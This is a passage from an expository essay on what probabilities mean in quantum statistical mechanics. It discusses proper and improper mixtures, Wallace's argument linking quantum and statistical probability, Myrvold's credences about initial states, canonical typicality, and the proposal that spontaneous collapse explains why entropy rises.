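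One spin from an entangled pair also has the same density matrix. Since the matrix fixes the Born-rule probabilities for every measurement on the spin, Alice will find half ups and half downs along any axis. She cannot learn which method Bob used from any experiment on her spins alone.

The three methods still differ. With either of the first two, Bob can keep a list of his coin tosses, and anyone who has the list can predict some results with certainty. With the third, even if Bob knows the complete state of each pair, standard quantum theory gives Alice's spin no further state that anyone could be ignorant of. Physicists call the mixtures produced by the first two methods proper and the one produced by the third improper.

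Goldstein and colleagues list four things a density matrix might represent: an observer's ignorance, a preparation procedure with varying results, a deliberately blurred description, or one part of an entangled whole. It is awkward to read the matrix as giving the shares of an ensemble in each state, because the same matrix fits an ensemble with half its spins up and half down as well as one with half left and half right. Classical probability densities are less ambiguous, since a density split evenly between two microstates is different from one split evenly between two others.

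### Wallace's argument

Wallace distinguishes two views of a physical theory. It is a tool for drawing conclusions from limited information on the inferential view, and a description of how systems behave, regardless of what anyone knows, on the dynamical view. He argues that we can't take one view of quantum mechanics and the other of statistical mechanics.

In classical physics, a microstate contains no probabilities, and statistical mechanics adds a distribution over microstates. Suppose we try to do the same in quantum theory, and say that a gas has probability $p_i$ of being in the state $\rho_i$. The average result we should expect for a measurement of any quantity $X$ is

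$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{Tr}(\rho_i X)=\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Big(\sum_i p_i\rho_i\Big)X\Big]$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix in round brackets on the right is itself a density matrix. A gas that simply *had* this state would give the same results, so the distribution over states adds nothing to the predictions. Nor is such a state far-fetched for a single gas, because a gas soon becomes entangled with its surroundings, like Alice's spin with its partner.

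If quantum states are credences, a distribution over them is a credence about credences, and the two combine into a single credence. If quantum states are physical, the gas can have the combined density matrix as its physical state, and statistical mechanics needs no probabilities of its own. Wallace concludes that we must take the same view of statistical mechanics as we do of quantum mechanics. His one exception is pilot-wave theory, which has a further distribution over particle positions. He also allows that thermodynamics may be partly inferential, insofar as it concerns what agents can do with heat and work.

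The argument casts doubt on a common textbook method, which spreads probability evenly over a gas's energy states as if the gas were in one of them. A gas needn't be in any state of exactly definite energy. Spreading probability evenly over a different set of perpendicular states that spans the same narrow range of energies gives the same matrix. This partly helps Jaynes, because the principle of indifference gives the same answer for each of these sets, although it gave different answers for speed and energy.

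### Why air isn't made of billiard balls

Wallace (2021), in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, shows that molecules in ordinary air are too light to behave classically, with definite positions and velocities that we merely don't know. A free particle's wave spreads, and it spreads faster if it starts narrower. Whatever its initial width, after a time $t$ the wave of a particle of mass $m$ is at least about $\sqrt{\hbar t/m}$ wide, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. With the figures Myrvold uses for nitrogen, this is about a billionth of a metre by the next collision, roughly three times the width of the molecule. Wallace's estimate for a much lighter molecule is thirty times its width.

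When a wave this broad hits another molecule, the collision leaves the two molecules entangled, in a superposition of bouncing off in many directions. So unless pilot-wave theory or something like it is true, there is no list of exact positions and velocities for Maxwell's demon to learn.

Boltzmann's equation still describes dilute gases very well. Wallace explains this with the Wigner function, which rewrites a quantum state as a function of position and momentum. The function can be negative, so it isn't an ordinary probability density. But between collisions it changes exactly as a classical density would, and the modern derivation of Boltzmann's equation applies to it almost unchanged. Wallace concludes that the equation's probabilities are Born-rule probabilities.

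If he is right, the argument from determinism no longer supports a credence reading for gases, because it relied on exact classical microstates. The probabilities could still be credences, but only if quantum probabilities are. A frequentist would have to give up Gibbs's copies, in which every molecule had a definite position, and count measurement results or something like Saunders's pieces of the quantum state. (Saunders, too, thinks all physical probability is quantum.)

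### Not knowing which state it is

Suppose Alice thinks quantum states are physical. She knows that Bob used his first method but hasn't seen his list, so she has a credence of 1/2 that the next spin is in the state "up" and 1/2 that it is in "down". This is ordinary ignorance of a physical fact. Wallace grants that this view is easy to understand, and thinks most writers on quantum statistical mechanics hold it, but he objects that the ignorance makes no difference to the predictions.

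It does make a difference when Bob shows Alice the list. If the entry is "up", her credence in that state rises to 1, and she will think the spin was in that state all along. Wallace can reply that the spin and the list together have a single density matrix, which predicts how the two will match. The matrix would again give the right predictions, but it doesn't follow that it is their physical state. If the coin landed heads and Bob prepared the spin up, the even mixture describes Alice's information, not the spin. A believer in many worlds could say that both coin results occurred, but only if quantum events decided the toss.

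Myrvold argues that credences about quantum states are needed for gases too. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change between measurements, is as reversible as Newton's laws, so it too allows states in which a gas gathers in a corner. In 2009 Noah Linden and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small part of a large quantum system spends nearly all of its time close to equilibrium. But this result concerns the very long run, and some of the states it covers first move further from equilibrium. To expect a particular gas to spread in the next minute, we must be confident that it isn't in one of those states. Myrvold proposes to treat this confidence as he did for roulette wheels, by showing that all reasonable credences about the initial state soon lead to nearly the same predictions.

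Wallace's derivation also needs a condition on the initial state, which excludes certain delicate correlations between molecules. He regards it as a constraint on the actual quantum state that adds no probability beyond what the state already contains. This view is coherent, but someone who uses the condition to make a prediction still needs a reason to believe that it holds, and may be more or less sure that it does. Wallace's and Myrvold's positions are therefore closer than they look. Wallace gives good reasons to think that statistical mechanics doesn't need a second kind of *objective* probability, while Myrvold shows that people still need credences about which state they are dealing with.

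This makes Wallace's conclusion stronger in one direction than in the other. A QBist can't say that a gas's density matrix gives physical chances, because the matrix is a quantum state. But someone who thinks quantum states are physical can have credences about which state a gas is in, just as Laplace had credences about the mass of Saturn.

### Thermal parts of a fully known whole

Statistical mechanics traditionally starts from ignorance of a system's exact state. Canonical typicality shows that a thermal distribution can arise without such ignorance. Suppose a small system is in weak contact with a much larger one, and the two together are isolated, have an energy within a narrow range, and are in a pure state (one that isn't a mixture). For nearly all such states of the whole, the density matrix of the small system is very close to Gibbs's canonical distribution. Igelspacher and colleagues,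 who extend the result to systems that exchange particles or react chemically, point out that it is stronger than the older derivation from a bath, which gave the canonical distribution only as an average over the states of the whole.

A row of spins shows how quickly this happens. Suppose all the states of the row have the same energy, so that the thermal probability of "up" is 1/2 for each spin. We then choose a pure state of the whole row at random and calculate the probability of "up" for the first spin.

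| Other spins in the row | Typical difference from 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.00035 |
| 100 | less than $10^{-15}$ |

Someone who knew the exact state of all 101 spins would still give the first one very nearly even odds. In classical physics, anyone who knows the exact state of a whole system also knows the exact state of each part, but entanglement prevents this in quantum theory. The first spin is like Alice's spin in Bob's third method.

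This undermines the idea that a thermal distribution must express missing information about a system's state. It doesn't refute the credence reading, because a QBist will say that the row's pure state represents somebody's credences, which imply the even odds for the first spin. Someone who thinks quantum states are physical will consider those odds as physical as any other Born-rule probability. A frequentist can say that if the first spin is measured in many rows with the same state, half the results will be up, but not that half the spins were up before the measurement.

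"Nearly all" again requires a measure, here the uniform one over pure states. A glass of warm water with an ice cube in it isn't in a typical state, but Igelspacher and colleagues have a further result for such cases. It assumes that every energy state of the whole system already looks thermal in its small parts. A small part then looks thermal at most times in the long run, whatever the initial state, so no measure over initial states is needed. However, the long run may be extremely long, so the result doesn't show that the ice will melt within hours.

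### Collapses as the source of randomness

Albert's *Time and Chance* makes a bolder proposal that depends on a change to quantum theory. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber suggested that collapses happen spontaneously, without measurement. In their theory, GRW, each particle has a small, fixed chance per second of a collapse, which concentrates its wave around a random place. At the rate they proposed, a single particle collapses about once every 300 million years, but a gas of $10^{23}$ particles has about ten million collapses every second.

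Albert observed that the microstates from which entropy would fall are rare and scattered among ordinary ones, so a tiny disturbance should turn one into an ordinary microstate. If collapses constantly supply such disturbances, entropy will almost certainly rise whatever state a gas starts in. Statistical mechanics would no longer need a probability distribution over initial states. The probability that ice melts and the probability that a spin is measured as up would both come from the chances of collapse.

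The philosopher Huw Price objected that this solves no problem. Coffee would cool without collapses as long as it started in an ordinary microstate, as nearly all coffee presumably does. Ismael, in *Do statistical mechanical probabilities need quantum shuffling?*, agrees about the universe as a whole. But thermodynamics is about small, temporarily isolated systems such as cups of coffee, and a claim about the probable history of the universe doesn't obviously imply anything about each cup. Something has to explain why the microstates of many unrelated cups are distributed the same way. Collapses would explain it, because they happen inside every cup.

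Ismael also considers a less demanding explanation, from the philosopher Stephen Leeds. No cup is perfectly isolated, and outside disturbances could have the same effect as collapses, even in a classical world. Albert had already rejected this idea, because in a deterministic world any randomness in the disturbances must come from the initial state of the surroundings, which again needs a probability distribution. Ismael answers that the disturbances only have to lack the extraordinary coordination that would keep a gas on course for lower entropy. This is a much weaker assumption than a uniform distribution, though it is still an assumption about how the world began. Ismael thinks experiment should settle which explanation is true.

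There is already some evidence against Albert's proposal. Myrvold repeats a worry that Albert discusses and credits to Lawrence Sklar and Philip Pearle. A gas of 100,000 molecules would have a collapse only about once in 3,000 years, but we expect it to spread through a small box in a fraction of a second. In spin-echo experiments, spins drift out of step until they look random, and then a pulse brings them back into order. The order could return only because collapses had not disturbed the spins, so collapses can't have caused the apparent randomness. If such small or well-shielded systems approach equilibrium without collapses, it is hard to see why larger ones should need them.

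te Vrugt, Tóth and Wittkowski (2021), in *Master equations for Wigner functions with spontaneous collapse*, tested the mechanism in computer simulations of moving molecules. They showed that a collapse acts like a small random kick to a particle's momentum. For a nitrogen molecule and the usual values of the theory's constants, the kick changes its speed by about 1.6 centimetres per second, compared with a typical speed of around 500 metres per second. They started from conditions that lead to falling entropy in classical physics, and the kicks did not restore normal behaviour. A simulation has far fewer molecules than a real gas, so this doesn't rule the mechanism out, but nobody has proved that it works either.

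In *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory*, Mukherjee (2025) argues that typical collapse theories can't bring every system to equilibrium. To reproduce the Born rule, collapses must on average preserve the weights of the possible outcomes, so they preserve some information about the initial state. Mukherjee therefore adds to the Schrödinger equation a second random process that conserves energy and drives individual large, isolated systems to equilibrium. In this theory, the probabilities for gases and for measurements are both physical chances, but they come from different terms in the law of motion.

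If either theory were right, believers in chance would have the simplest account of why ice melts. Credences and frequencies would relate to those chances as Lewis described. A follower of Lewis could still hold that the chances summarise what happens in the world, and a QBist could treat even the law of collapse as somebody's expectation. Either theory would give gases and measurements the same type of probability, but would not settle what a chance is.
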